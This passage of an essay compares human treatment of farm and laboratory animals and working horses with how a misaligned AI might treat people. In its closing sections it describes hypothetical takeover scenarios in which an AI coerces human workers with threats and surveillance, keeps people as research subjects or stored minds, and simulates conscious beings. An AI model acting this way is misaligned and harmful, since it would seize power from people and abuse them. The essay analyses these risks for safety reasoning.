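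Rios and colleagues nonetheless recommend 375 square centimetres per hen up to 45 weeks and 450 after that, because these densities maintained output per hen and kept more birds alive. A farmer who is short of cages would count output per cage instead. There must be a limit to crowding, since badly overcrowded hens stop laying or die, and some poultry advisers have told farmers that they would make more money with one hen fewer per cage. The most profitable number of hens per cage can still be well above the number that is best for the hens.

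Other trials found similar effects on individual birds. *Effects on productivity and aggressive behavior of laying hens* (Cunningham and Gvaryahu, 1987) compared five hens per cage with seven. The more crowded hens laid fewer eggs each and had poorer feathers, but were no more likely to die. *Effects of type of cage partition, cage shape, and bird density* (Ramos, Anderson and Adams, 1986) found that hens with 464 square centimetres each laid 4.9% more eggs than hens with less room. Gains of that size make up for removing only a small share of the hens. A farmer who removed a quarter of them would need the rest to lay a third more eggs to keep output level.

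*Stocking density effects on turkey hen performance to 11 weeks of age*, a Canadian trial, reports income at different densities. When the final density doubled from 30 to 60 kilograms of bird per square metre, net income per bird fell only from 6.87 to 6.56 Canadian dollars, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Net income per room rose from 1,707 to 3,144 dollars. These figures deduct only the cost of chicks and feed, but counting the building's fixed costs would strengthen the case for filling it.

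### Where profit protects animals

Some kinds of suffering cost the farmer money. Rough handling on the way to slaughter lowers a carcass's value because processors have to trim off the bruised meat. Severe stress shortly before slaughter can also spoil the colour and texture of pork and beef. When a hen dies early, the farmer loses the eggs she would have laid.

Giving animals more space is sometimes profitable too. WATTAgNet's *Relationship between hen welfare and egg production* describes preliminary research at Michigan State University in which hens with at least 116 square inches each (about 750 square centimetres) laid slightly more eggs than hens with less space. *The Relationship between Animal Welfare and Farm Profitability*, a study of Chinese egg farms, identifies ways better welfare could raise income.

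This protection covers only suffering that affects the product. A bruise from early in an animal's life heals before slaughter and costs the farmer nothing, however much it hurt. Boredom and fear matter to the business only if they reduce growth or laying.

Even when animals' suffering costs the farmer money, the cheapest remedy may not be the kindest. Crowded hens peck one another, sometimes to death. More room might reduce the pecking, but it is often cheaper to change the hens to fit the housing by cutting off the tips of their beaks.

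### Breeding animals to suit the use

Selective breeding changes animals much more deeply. In a study published in 2014, Zuidhof and his team at the University of Alberta compared three strains of broiler chicken. Breeders had stopped selecting one strain in 1957 and another in 1978, so these birds kept the genetics of those years. The third was the 2005 version of the Ross 308, a commercial strain. The team raised 180 chicks of each strain for 56 days on the same modern feed and in the same kind of pens, so that any differences in growth would come from breeding.

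| Measure | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | 2005 strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 56 days | 0.9 kg | 1.8 kg | 4.2 kg |
| Feed per kg of weight gained, first 42 days | 2.9 kg | 1.9 kg | 1.7 kg |
| Feed per kg of breast meat, days 22 to 56 | 28 kg | 17 kg | 9 kg |

At the same age, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much as the 1957 birds, and their main breast muscle was about 80% larger as a share of body weight. The 1957 birds wasted some of their feed, which makes them look less efficient than they were, but the difference in feed efficiency is too large for waste to explain. Feed makes up about two-thirds of the cost of producing chicken, so the savings were large.

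The experiment measured growth and meat, so it can't show how much the birds suffered. Earlier research had linked selection for fast growth to skeletal defects, metabolic disorders and changes in immune function. Zuidhof's team noticed that the modern birds stood with their legs further apart, and thought the birds had probably changed posture to balance their heavier bodies.

Broilers go to slaughter at a few weeks old, but their parents have to live long enough to breed. If the parents ate as much as they wanted, they would grow too heavy to stay healthy and fertile. Farmers therefore restrict their feed, and birds bred for a huge appetite spend much of their lives hungry.

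Breeders selected chickens for growth and yield because these traits were valuable and easy to measure. This damaged the birds' health without anyone having to want lame or hungry chickens. Breeders can also select for strong legs and hearts, and they have more reason to do so when sick birds cost them money. In principle, they could even produce animals that suffer less in confinement. But breeding can also make suffering harder to undo, because a kinder owner who took over a flock of fast-growing broilers could give them more room but couldn't change their bodies.

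### Male chicks

Farmers once kept hens for eggs and ate the cockerels. Breeders then developed separate strains for eggs and meat. Males of the egg strains lay no eggs and grow too slowly to compete with broilers, so they lost their value, as working horses did when engines replaced them. Hatcheries usually kill these male chicks within a day of hatching, by gassing or shredding them.

In the EU alone, hatcheries kill about 330 million male chicks a year, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). Germany and France have already banned the practice. A leaked draft of new EU rules would end it across the bloc after a five-year transition, or ten years for hatcheries that export chicks. Hatcheries would mainly switch to in-ovo sexing, which lets them identify and discard eggs with male embryos before they hatch.

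A hatchery is indifferent to male chicks by the vanishing test, because it would save money if they disappeared. In-ovo sexing nearly achieves this. Hatcheries that don't use it still hatch males in vast numbers, because they can't produce hens otherwise. So an agent may create beings it is indifferent to as a by-product of making useful ones.

For someone focused on suffering, the hens probably matter more than the male chicks, though many people find the killing of chicks especially shocking. A male chick lives for about a day, while a hen may spend well over a year in a cage. The EU draft attributes about a third of its expected rise in egg production costs to ending chick culling. If that money could instead get hens out of cages sooner, it might prevent more suffering.

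### What weak concern buys

Most people say they care about farm animals, and many vote accordingly. In a 2023 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, 84% of EU citizens said farm animals in their country should be better protected. *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaign fact sheet from Animal Wellness Action and the Center for Humane Economy, reports that 63% of California voters backed Proposition 12 and 78% of Massachusetts voters backed Question 3. These laws require pork sold in either state to come from farms where pregnant sows can stand up, lie down, turn around and extend their limbs. Brambell's committee had asked for much the same more than fifty years earlier.

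Shoppers show less concern for farm animals than voters do. About 63% of California voters backed an earlier measure against cages in 2008, when most eggs sold in the state came from caged hens. In Britain, colony cages (large enriched cages) still supply about 4.3 million cases of eggs a year, according to FarmingUK's *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under proposed cage ban* (2026). At 360 eggs a case, that is about 1.5 billion eggs.

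The gap has several possible explanations. A shopper who pays extra helps only a few hens, whereas a law helps all of them and spreads the cost across everyone. Some voters may not think about the price until they reach the shop. Others may not notice what they are buying, since 36% of the British egg market goes to food service or processed products. Concern may therefore be real but have little effect unless somebody gives people an easy way to act on it.

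Replacing colony cages with barns would cost little. The British Free Range Egg Producers Association, an industry group, estimates that barn eggs cost 5p to 8p more per dozen to produce than eggs from colony cages. For all 1.5 billion eggs, that comes to between £6.5 million and £10.3 million a year, or about 9p to 15p for each person in Britain. The group also thinks that replacing the cages would take 4 million to 5.9 million barn places, so the extra cost per hen would be very roughly £2 a year.

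The Commission's leaked draft gives similarly low estimates. Production costs would rise by about 0.3 euro cents per egg, including the cost of ending chick culling, and consumer prices by about 0.53%. A US field study found a much larger difference. Cage-free eggs cost 24 cents more per dozen to produce, according to WATTAgNet, or 30% to 40% more, according to UC Davis' *Examining the effects of hen housing* (2015). But that study used cheaper conventional cages as its baseline, whereas European farmers have already paid for enriched ones, and about two-thirds of EU hens are already cage-free.

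A cage-free label also does not guarantee a better life. In the US study, cage-free hens had the strongest bones because they could move the most, but they died at more than twice the rate of the other hens, mostly from disease. Hens in enriched colonies had the best overall health. A ban on cages gives hens more freedom to move, but how much suffering it prevents depends partly on how well farmers manage the new barns.

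Even cheap reforms have been slow to become law. Nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition against cages, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and campaigners took it to court. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not issuing a new timetable, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026). The ruling did not itself ban any cages.

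About 135 million EU hens, 34.5% of the flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025. Under the leaked draft, existing cage farms would have 12 years to convert, so they could have until 2040 if the law came into force in 2028. The Commission expects to present the formal proposal on 9 December 2026, and the text could still change. It plans separate rules for pigs by July 2027, but its plans don't cover ducks or rabbits.

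The British government has proposed banning new colony cages from January 2027 and phasing out existing ones by January 2032, but has not made a final decision. Its independent Animal Welfare Committee warns that cheaper eggs from caged hens abroad could undercut British farmers. If that happened, a ban would move some of the suffering overseas. The EU draft would reportedly require comparable standards for imported poultry products to prevent this.

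In the US, the pork industry has fought the state laws for years. The Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 in 2023, and the House of Representatives later included a clause in its Farm Bill that would have overridden such laws. The Senate Agriculture Committee left the override out of its draft, and Humane World for Animals has since announced the override's defeat in *Major victory*. Millstein (2026), in *Proposition 12 Is the Animal Welfare Law With Nine Lives*, describes how Proposition 12 survived opposition from Congress, the Trump administration and pork producers.

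Human concern for hens can be compared with the slight concern in Christiano's argument. For someone in Britain earning £30,000 a year, 15p is five millionths of their income. That is at least 5,000 times the share of an AI's resources that Christiano thinks sparing humanity would take. The slow progress on cages therefore doesn't show that an AI would refuse to give up that much smaller share.

The campaign against cages for hens suggests that slight concern may do little by itself. Most shoppers never set out to free hens. A small number of people who cared strongly collected signatures, wrote ballot measures and went to court, which gave everyone else an easy way to act on a mild preference. People under the control of a misaligned AI might not have the kind of allies that hens had among the humans who controlled their lives. They would then depend on the AI to act on its own slight concern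 without anyone pressing it.

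## Research animals and use for knowledge

Laboratories keep animals mainly for information. A farm has to produce eggs every day, but a laboratory needs to make a discovery only once, and everyone can then use it. In principle, each answered question ends the need for more animals, but researchers keep finding new questions, and some answers go out of date. Vaccine makers, for example, may have to test each batch on animals, and the result applies only to that batch. According to the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026), batch potency tests, which check that a product is strong enough, accounted for 454,749 uses of animals in the EU and Norway in 2023, more than any other kind of test required by regulators.

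An animal's suffering can spoil an experiment, whereas a hen's suffering doesn't change the price of her eggs. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's progress report *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), the stress of laboratory life can alter an animal's immune system and metabolism and so distort the data. Even researchers who don't care about their mice may therefore want them calm. But researchers who study pain, fear or depression usually have to cause it first, and many safety tests measure how ill the animals become.

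Some experiments yield more information when the animal suffers more. Suppose a little more suffering lowers the animal's welfare by d and raises the yield by g. The agent's net gain is then bg − cd, where b and c are the weights it puts on yield and welfare. An experimenter with some concern for the animal has a positive c and goes ahead only if the information matters more to them than the suffering. Once the question is answered, g drops to zero and the experimenter has no reason to continue, but a cruel agent would carry on because its c is negative, which means it values the suffering itself.

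### How many animals, and how badly they suffer

Researchers worldwide used an estimated 79.9 million animals in procedures in 2015, 37% more than the equivalent figure for 2005. The 2015 estimate combines national statistics from 37 countries with a model that predicts animal use in 142 others from the number of scientific papers they publish. A broader total of 192.1 million adds animals killed for their tissues, animals used to maintain genetically modified strains, and animals bred for research but never used. People slaughter about 450 times as many land animals for food each year.

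The largest uncertainty is in the United States, where the Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover rats and mice bred for research, so laboratories don't have to report them. Inverse could only estimate that American researchers killed between 10 million and 100 million in 2015. In 2021 Larry Carbone, a laboratory animal vet, extrapolated from the records of 16 large institutions and estimated that the country uses about 111 million rats and mice a year. Research groups disputed the figure, but if it is close to right, the worldwide estimates are probably too low.

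European authorities count more carefully and grade how much each animal suffered. Great Britain recorded 2.54 million procedures in 2025, the fewest since the current law took effect in 1986, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). About 1.32 million of these were experiments, and the rest were for breeding genetically altered animals. The EU and Norway recorded 8.08 million uses in 2023, excluding breeding.

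| Severity | What it means | British experiments, 2025 | EU and Norway, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-threshold | Less than the pain of a skilled injection | 17.2% | Counted as mild |
| Mild | Slight or brief suffering | 49% | 51.9% |
| Moderate | A clear disturbance that does not threaten life | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| Severe | A major departure from normal health and well-being | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Non-recovery | The animal never wakes from the anaesthetic | 4% | 3.1% |

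These shares amount to roughly 17,000 severe experiments in Britain and 703,000 severe uses in the EU and Norway. The European Commission advises against comparing the severity figures of different countries, because each does a different mix of research. Britain's severe share was 3.4% in 2024, so it can change a great deal in a year. The grades also leave out harm from housing and transport, so a mouse that spends its life bored in a small cage and has one injection counts as a mild case at most.

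Much of the severe suffering of research animals in Europe has little to do with studying distress. The ascites method, one of the worst procedures, produces antibodies. Technicians inject tumour-like cells into a mouse's abdomen, which swells with fluid containing the antibodies. Laboratories in the EU and Norway, nearly all of them in France, used about 36,000 mice this way in 2023, and 95% suffered severely. The suffering is a by-product, as it is on a farm. Severe suffering is also common in tests to find the dose or concentration that kills half the animals. Researchers in these tests measure the harm to learn how poisonous the substance is.

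### Experiments that needed distress

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier tested whether dogs give up when nothing they do can stop their pain. They strapped dogs into harnesses and gave them electric shocks. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight received shocks of the same length but could not stop them, and eight more received none. A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box with a barrier across the middle and shocked it through the floor ten times. The dog could escape by jumping the barrier.

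Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials. The dogs that had been able to stop them did about as well as those that had never been shocked. Since both shocked groups had felt similar pain, the difference seemed to come from the lack of control. Seligman and Maier called the effect learned helplessness, and it became an influential model of human depression.

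Answering the question took far more animals than the 24 dogs. Researchers spent decades repeating and extending the work, mostly on rats. In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that they had got the explanation backwards. Passivity is the brain's default response to prolonged distress, and what an animal learns is that it has control.

In *Total Social Isolation in Monkeys* (1965), Harry Harlow of the University of Wisconsin and colleagues described keeping rhesus monkeys alone in chambers from soon after birth for three, six or twelve months to study the effects of growing up without company. Most of those isolated for three months recovered, although one refused to eat after its release and died. Six months of isolation badly damaged the monkeys' ability to play and mix with others. Those isolated for twelve months showed almost no social behaviour, and the team had to stop putting them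 with normally raised monkeys because the other monkeys attacked them.

Harlow and his student Stephen Suomi later tried to make monkeys depressed by confining them in a steel chamber with sloping sides, which Harlow called the "pit of despair". They also found that isolated monkeys could recover much of their social behaviour if they spent time with younger, normally raised ones. They could test this treatment only because they had first damaged the monkeys by isolating them.

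The forced swim test is a milder procedure still in use. In its standard form, a researcher puts a mouse or rat in a cylinder of water that it can't climb out of and measures how long it struggles before it floats. Antidepressants usually make rodents struggle for longer, so drug developers have used the test to screen new ones. Critics say that floating may be a sensible way to save energy and reveal little about despair. The Home Office counted 93 forced swims in Britain in 2025, all on mice and all of moderate severity. But 53 came from a memory test in which researchers may remove the platform that lets a mouse out of the water, so at most 40 were tests of depression.

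By the tests in the opening section, all these experimenters used suffering as a means, as the pain researcher did. Seligman and Maier could not have learned about helplessness from dogs that felt nothing when shocked, but they had no use for the dogs' pain beyond the data.

The experimenters' words and actions fit this reading. In *Learned Optimism* (1990), Seligman recalls being troubled by the dogs' suffering and deciding to give up such work once he had the basic answers. He later studied helplessness in human volunteers, using loud noise and unsolvable problems. Harlow told a newspaper in 1974 that he had no love for his monkeys and cared only whether they would give him something to publish. Seligman seems to have had a positive c and Harlow a c near zero, yet both made animals suffer on purpose. Seligman's concern affected how long he continued the work more than how he treated the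 dogs during it.

Several large drug companies stopped using the forced swim test after campaigners pressed them and scientists questioned how well it predicted which drugs would work. This also suggests that the companies used mice to gain knowledge rather than out of cruelty, since someone who wanted mice to be distressed for its own sake wouldn't care how well the test predicted anything.

### From Descartes to the three Rs

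Physiologists cut open living animals long before they had anaesthetics. René Descartes did so in the seventeenth century, and argued that animals are machines without minds. Scholars disagree about whether he thought they felt nothing, but some of his followers thought so. A person who believes that animals feel nothing will treat them much as an indifferent person would, however kind they are to beings they think can feel. Voltaire objected that anatomists who dissected a living dog found that it had the same organs of feeling as they did. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham argued that what matters is whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

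By the 1870s, when a dispute over vivisection reached the British government, few physiologists denied that animals felt pain. The microbiologist Emanuel Klein told a Royal Commission in 1875 that he used anaesthetics mainly for his own convenience and had "no regard at all" for the suffering of the animals. Anaesthetics had been available since the 1840s, and they must have spared animals a great deal of pain, because even people like Klein had reason to use them to keep dogs from struggling or biting.

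Klein's evidence shocked the commissioners, and Parliament passed the Cruelty to Animals Act in 1876. Experimenters now needed a licence, and their work had to promise new physiological knowledge or knowledge useful for saving life or relieving suffering. They also had to use an anaesthetic, unless they held a certificate stating that anaesthesia would defeat the purpose of the experiment. The law therefore still allowed suffering as a means where nothing else would work. It also did little to limit the number of experiments. The reported total rose from a few hundred a year at first to more than five million a year in the early 1970s.

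In 1959 the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch published *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, which introduced what people now call the three Rs:

- **Replacement** means using something that can't feel, such as cells in a dish, in place of a conscious animal.
- **Reduction** means getting the same amount of information from fewer animals.
- **Refinement** means making the procedures less painful for the animals that researchers still use.

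The three Rs (replacement, reduction and refinement) are all meant to preserve the information an experiment provides. A researcher with only slight concern for animals can accept them as long as they take little extra money or effort, and Russell and Burch argued that humane methods often produce better science. An agent could follow the same advice by running its experiments on simulations, provided that the simulations were not detailed enough to suffer. But none of the three Rs requires a researcher to leave a question unanswered when answering it would cause too much suffering.

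In Europe, the authorities that license animal research projects have to weigh the likely harm against the likely benefit. American institutions have committees that review proposed experiments with the three Rs in mind. In a 2001 study in *Science*, Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested how consistent these committees were. They sent 150 proposals, already reviewed by committees at 50 institutions, to a second committee at another institution. The two committees agreed no more often than chance, even about painful experiments. Committees may still improve experiments by asking for better pain relief, but on this evidence an animal's protection depends heavily on which committee reads the proposal.

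### Where concern helped and where cheaper methods did

Among research animals, chimpanzees benefited most from concern for their welfare. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that most current research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. In 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, decided to retire most of its several hundred chimpanzees and keep 50 in reserve. In 2015 another agency listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, which meant that laboratories needed a permit for harmful experiments. That November the NIH announced that it would also retire the last 50 and stop supporting invasive research on chimpanzees.

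Campaigners and public sympathy had forced a decision about research on chimpanzees, but by then scientists had little left to lose. They had other ways to do most of the work, and chimpanzees are expensive to keep. The animals were also few and unusually like people. Cosmetics testing is a similar case. Britain banned animal tests of whether cosmetics are safe for users in 1998, and since 2023 the government has refused licences to test chemicals used only in cosmetics. The Home Office recorded no such tests in 2025. The public gave up very little, since shops already sold plenty of cosmetics.

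Pregnancy testing changed for more practical reasons. From the 1930s, laboratories injected women's urine into frogs or rabbits and looked for eggs or changes in the animals' ovaries. In the 1960s they began switching to chemical kits, which were quicker and did not require laboratories to keep animals.

A cheaper method can also move harm to another species. Drug makers once checked injections for fever-causing contamination by giving samples to rabbits and taking their temperatures. Many switched to a test that uses a reagent made from horseshoe crab blood. The FDA has given different figures for the number of crabs caught each year, over a million in one place and hundreds of thousands in another. Most survive the bleeding. In March 2026 the agency updated its guidance to make it easier to use a synthetic version of the reagent, which works equally well.

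European figures show how much depends on having a substitute.

| Use in the EU and Norway | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever tests on injected products | 29,815 | 17,770 | −40% |
| Batch potency tests | 752,958 | 454,749 | −40% |
| Ascites method | 54,941 | 35,981 | −35% |
| Skin allergy tests | 37,606 | 29,365 | −22% |
| Tests for harm to developing young | 63,271 | 89,010 | +41% |
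| Tests for harm to reproduction | 58,562 | 84,259 | +44% |

The European Commission links the fall in several kinds of regulatory animal testing, including fever and batch tests, to the adoption of alternatives. But the FDA acknowledges that no validated replacement exists for animal tests of harm to developing young. Regulators want to protect pregnant women and babies, so concern for one vulnerable group leads to more experiments on another.

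Technology is only part of the explanation. EU law, which people who cared about animals campaigned for, also obliges laboratories to use a recognised non-animal method where one exists. But a substitute doesn't always end a practice. Laboratories can grow antibodies in cell culture instead of using the ascites method, which produces them in the abdomens of live mice. Britain recorded no use of the ascites method in 2025, but laboratories elsewhere in Europe still used it on tens of thousands of mice in 2023.

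Total animal use in the EU and Norway fell 10% between 2018 and 2023, and severe uses fell 28%. First-time use of mammals fell 19%, while that of fish rose 12%. Much fish research concerns the fish themselves, including their diseases, diet and welfare, so these figures don't show that laboratories are replacing mice with fish because people care less about fish. Even the species people favour are only partly protected. British law allows experiments on dogs, cats, horses and primates only when no other species will do, but experiments on dogs rose 9% in 2025 and those on primates rose 15%. Most of these dog and primate experiments were tests to satisfy regulators.

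### The American and British plans

Regulators are now trying to reduce the animal testing they require. In April 2025 the FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* set out a plan to replace animal studies in stages with computer models, tests on human cells and "organs-on-chips", small devices that hold living human tissue. The agency began with monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs that companies usually test on monkeys. Draft guidance from December 2025 advises that some of these drugs need no monkey studies, and that most no longer need a six-month monkey study if the company does a three-month study and reviews the other evidence about risk.

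A typical antibody programme uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, for a total of up to $7.2 million. The FDA expects the change to spare hundreds of primates a year, but it has yet to build a system for tracking how many animals drug developers use.

Its case for change rests on science as well as cost and welfare. More than 90% of drugs that seem safe in animals never win approval, but this is limited evidence against animal safety tests, because many of those drugs fail for not working, which safety tests aren't meant to detect. The antibody TGN1412 is stronger evidence. Monkeys tolerated up to 500 times the planned human dose, but in 2006 the drug caused multiple organ failure in human volunteers because its target works differently in monkeys. Tests on human blood cells can now detect this kind of reaction.

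On 21 September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests", so that nobody can read the regulations as requiring animals (FDA, 2026). The rule doesn't ban animal studies or change how much evidence a company must supply. Its effect will depend on whether companies trust reviewers to accept alternatives, and whether regulators abroad accept them too. Experts quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing* warn that removing animals from drug development in any meaningful way is still a long way off.

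Britain's November 2025 strategy, *Replacing Animals in Science*, set early targets that required little change. The government wanted laboratories to use only validated alternatives for official fever tests by the end of 2025, and for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy tests by the end of 2026. In 2025, British laboratories did no official fever tests on animals, and no skin or eye irritation tests on animals to meet British rules. Rabbits were therefore already spared the official eye tests that Regan wrote about. Skin allergy tests used 31 mice. The strategy also aims to stop licensing the forced swim test as a model of depression. On the 2025 figures, this would affect at most 40 mice a year.

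The plan can't have contributed much to the fall in total British procedures in 2025, because it was published that November, and the figures for 2026 will not appear until 2027. Its clearest product so far is a resource that helps companies find alternatives, described in *Supporting the use of replacement approaches in regulatory safety assessment* by the NC3Rs, the national centre that promotes the three Rs. Campaigners want faster action. In *Help to replace animal tests with alternatives that are available NOW*, Animal Defenders International complains that some deadlines run to 2030 and that nobody can clearly track whether laboratories adopt the available methods. The Home Office plans to publish figures for more of the tests in the strategy, including heart safety studies on dogs and primates, which would partly address this complaint.

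Both plans have so far made the fastest progress where change was cheap or already under way. Monkeys attract sympathy and cost up to $50,000 each, so the FDA could justify starting with them on grounds of either sympathy or cost. Mice and fish attract less sympathy and cost far less, and they made up 72% of the animals in British experiments in 2025.

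## Whether machines would have a use for people or other minds

People keep hens for eggs and mice for data, and some campaigners fear that a more powerful AI would keep people for its own purposes. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), an essay by the American animal rights group Rise for Animals, presents the popular form of this argument. It quotes Soares's warning that AI may end up "treating humans like we treat any other animal". It also describes a news anchor who poisons the ants in her kitchen without hating them and expects AI to apply the same logic to people. The essay concludes that extinction may not be the worst prospect, because AI could breed, confine and slaughter people as farmers do livestock.

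The vanishing test separates the ants, which the anchor would be glad to lose, from the hens, which a farmer depends on. If an AI treated people like the ants, people would probably die, but the AI would have no reason to breed more of them.

The essay also combines two arguments. The first is that people exploit animals because they can and because they benefit, and a stronger AI would do the same to people. The second is that AI learns from people to exploit others. Sam Tucker of the animal advocacy group Open Paws argues that people justify using animals on the grounds that people are more intelligent, and that an AI trained to think this way would treat people badly too.

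The argument from example concerns the weight the agent puts on welfare, which is c in the formula for K. An AI that had absorbed human attitudes to animals might set c near zero for anyone less intelligent than itself. That would only remove a reason not to farm people. To want to farm them, the AI would also have to get something from them worth more than their upkeep, and absorbing those attitudes would not make people any more useful to it. AI also learns from a culture that condemns slavery and cruelty, so researchers have begun to run experiments to find out which attitudes a model picks up.

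### The cheaper substitute

The main objection to the argument from self-interest is that an AI able to farm humanity could get the same goods without people, using fewer resources. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people as a source of energy. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of it from food, so the machines would get more energy by burning the food.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, report a similar argument by the writer Ben West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They farm animals intensively because it is the most efficient way to produce meat, so they might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for slaves and forced labour. West does not consider the argument conclusive, since efficiency could also favour practices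 that cause suffering.

People could be quite productive and still not be worth keeping. If the land and energy that sustain a person could run a machine that produces more, K is negative.

But a substitute has to provide what the agent wants. People have always been able to get protein from beans, and they still slaughter more animals each year, largely because they like meat. An AI that wanted something specifically human would not be satisfied with a more efficient machine.

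### What happened to working horses

American horses and mules are the best-documented example of a workforce that lost its use. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives the figures.

| Year | Horses and mules in the US |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

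The horse population fell by 88% in 45 years. Earlier machines had mostly increased the demand for horses, according to the essay *Learning more from horse employment history*. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but horses were still needed to carry passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The petrol engine was different because tractors and lorries eventually did nearly everything a working horse could do.

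Some economists argue that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it can be worthwhile to leave people the tasks at which they are least far behind. Tabarrok (2025) defends the view that very capable AI would not make human labour worthless in *What About The Horses?*, and reports that critics often respond by citing horses as a counterexample.

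The essay on horse employment uses invented figures to explain why comparative advantage didn't save horses. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (5 tons for one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A horse that ploughs one acre frees a fifth of the tractor's day, in which the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. The farmer gains from keeping the horse only if this extra hauling earns more than the horse costs to keep. Hay halved in price between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed, but they also needed shelter, vets and the farmer's time.

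Most of the decline came from farmers breeding fewer horses. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reported that about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918, and that 43% of farm horses were at least ten years old. Slaughter became common later. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. By 1956 the share was 49%, and most of the meat became dog and cat food. Economic historians quoted in the essay on horse employment think farmers had kept many of their old animals partly out of affection.

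The horses and mules that stayed on farms had little to do. Csorba found that about two-thirds of the farms that still used them in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year.

Horse numbers then recovered, to about 9.2 million in 2003 on one estimate. By US Equestrian's breakdown of that figure, 81% of the horses were for recreation, showing or racing. The American Horse Council's *Economic Impact Study* puts the number at 6.65 million in 2023. Few of them do traditional work. In Maryland, horses doing such work make up about 3,100 of the 92,700 that households own, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024).

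Mules did not recover. *6 Million Mules* (Klinkenborg, 2017) reports nearly 6 million in 1925 and 28,000 in 2007. Most had pulled ploughs, and few people wanted a mule for any other reason. Horses survived in large numbers because people enjoy riding and watching them, and a machine can't easily replace a horse in a horse race.

If people stopped being useful to an AI, as horses stopped being useful on farms, their numbers might dwindle without anyone farming them. The survival of any who remained would depend on whether the AI wanted something only a human could provide. But tractors took decades to replace horses, partly because early ones couldn't work among growing crops. People could also suffer a great deal while an AI still needed them.

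### Possible uses for people

The table lists four uses an AI might have for people. Nobody has good evidence about how long each use would last, so the last column gives the event that would probably end it.

| Use | What people would provide | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour during a takeover | Work in power stations, mines and chip factories | Robots that can build and repair other robots |
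| Allies in a transition | Access, political support and protection | The AI no longer needs anyone's cooperation |
| Study | Evidence about how evolved minds behave | Records or simulations that answer the AI's questions |
| Stored minds for trade | A rare product that others might want | A sale, or the discovery that there are no buyers |

An AI that took power before it had many robots would need people to keep its hardware running, and might pay or force them to do it. Skilled workers can sabotage machinery, which would give the AI some reason to treat them tolerably, but it could also rely on threats and surveillance. It might need these workers for years, though probably for less time if it were good at designing robots. Political allies would be in a stronger position at first because the AI would need their willing help. Once the AI was secure, these allies would have to rely on its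 goodwill or its reasons for keeping promises.

A superintelligence could have a use for people as research subjects for longer than for other purposes, but it would need fewer of them. It might want to understand humans to predict how other evolved species would behave if it met them. As with laboratory animals, it would need subjects only while it had new questions. A sufficiently detailed brain scan might also let it study a person without keeping a living body.

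Trade in stored minds could last longest. Greenblatt thinks an AI might store human minds because aliens could pay for them. Storing brain scans would use very little of the AI's resources. A stored mind that nobody runs experiences nothing, so the AI could keep it for a billion years without causing suffering.

The danger to a copied mind would begin when someone ran it. Buyers who cared about humans would probably want to give the copies good lives, and an AI hoping to sell to them would have a reason to keep the minds intact. Other buyers might want subjects for experiments, and could run the same mind thousands of times. The seller might also run copies to check that they worked.

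The first two uses involve people already alive and would probably end with the transition. They could cause terrible suffering, but it is hard to see how they could produce an s-risk. Copied minds could produce one, because an agent can make as many copies as its computers can run.

### When the substitute can suffer

Replacing human workers with digital minds could create new victims, because digital minds might be able to suffer, unlike the tractors that replaced horses. The objection that machines would have more efficient substitutes for people is then much less reassuring, because the most efficient worker could be one that suffers.

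The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm to minds inside a computation. Sotala and Gloor take an example from his *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to learn about human psychology, and then destroys them. Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, describes a book by Rourke that uses the term more broadly, for any abuse or exploitation of digital minds.

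The AI safety site Arbital describes several ways an AI could create such minds without setting out to harm anyone:

- It might model people in order to predict them, and the models might be detailed enough to be people themselves.
- It might simulate whole alien civilisations, including their inhabitants.
- It might find that the most efficient design for part of its own thinking includes smaller conscious agents.
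- If it were conscious, it might run and delete many conscious models of itself while deciding how to change its own design.

An AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common intelligent aliens are. If the simulated animals could feel, this would repeat much of the suffering of wild animals, perhaps many times.

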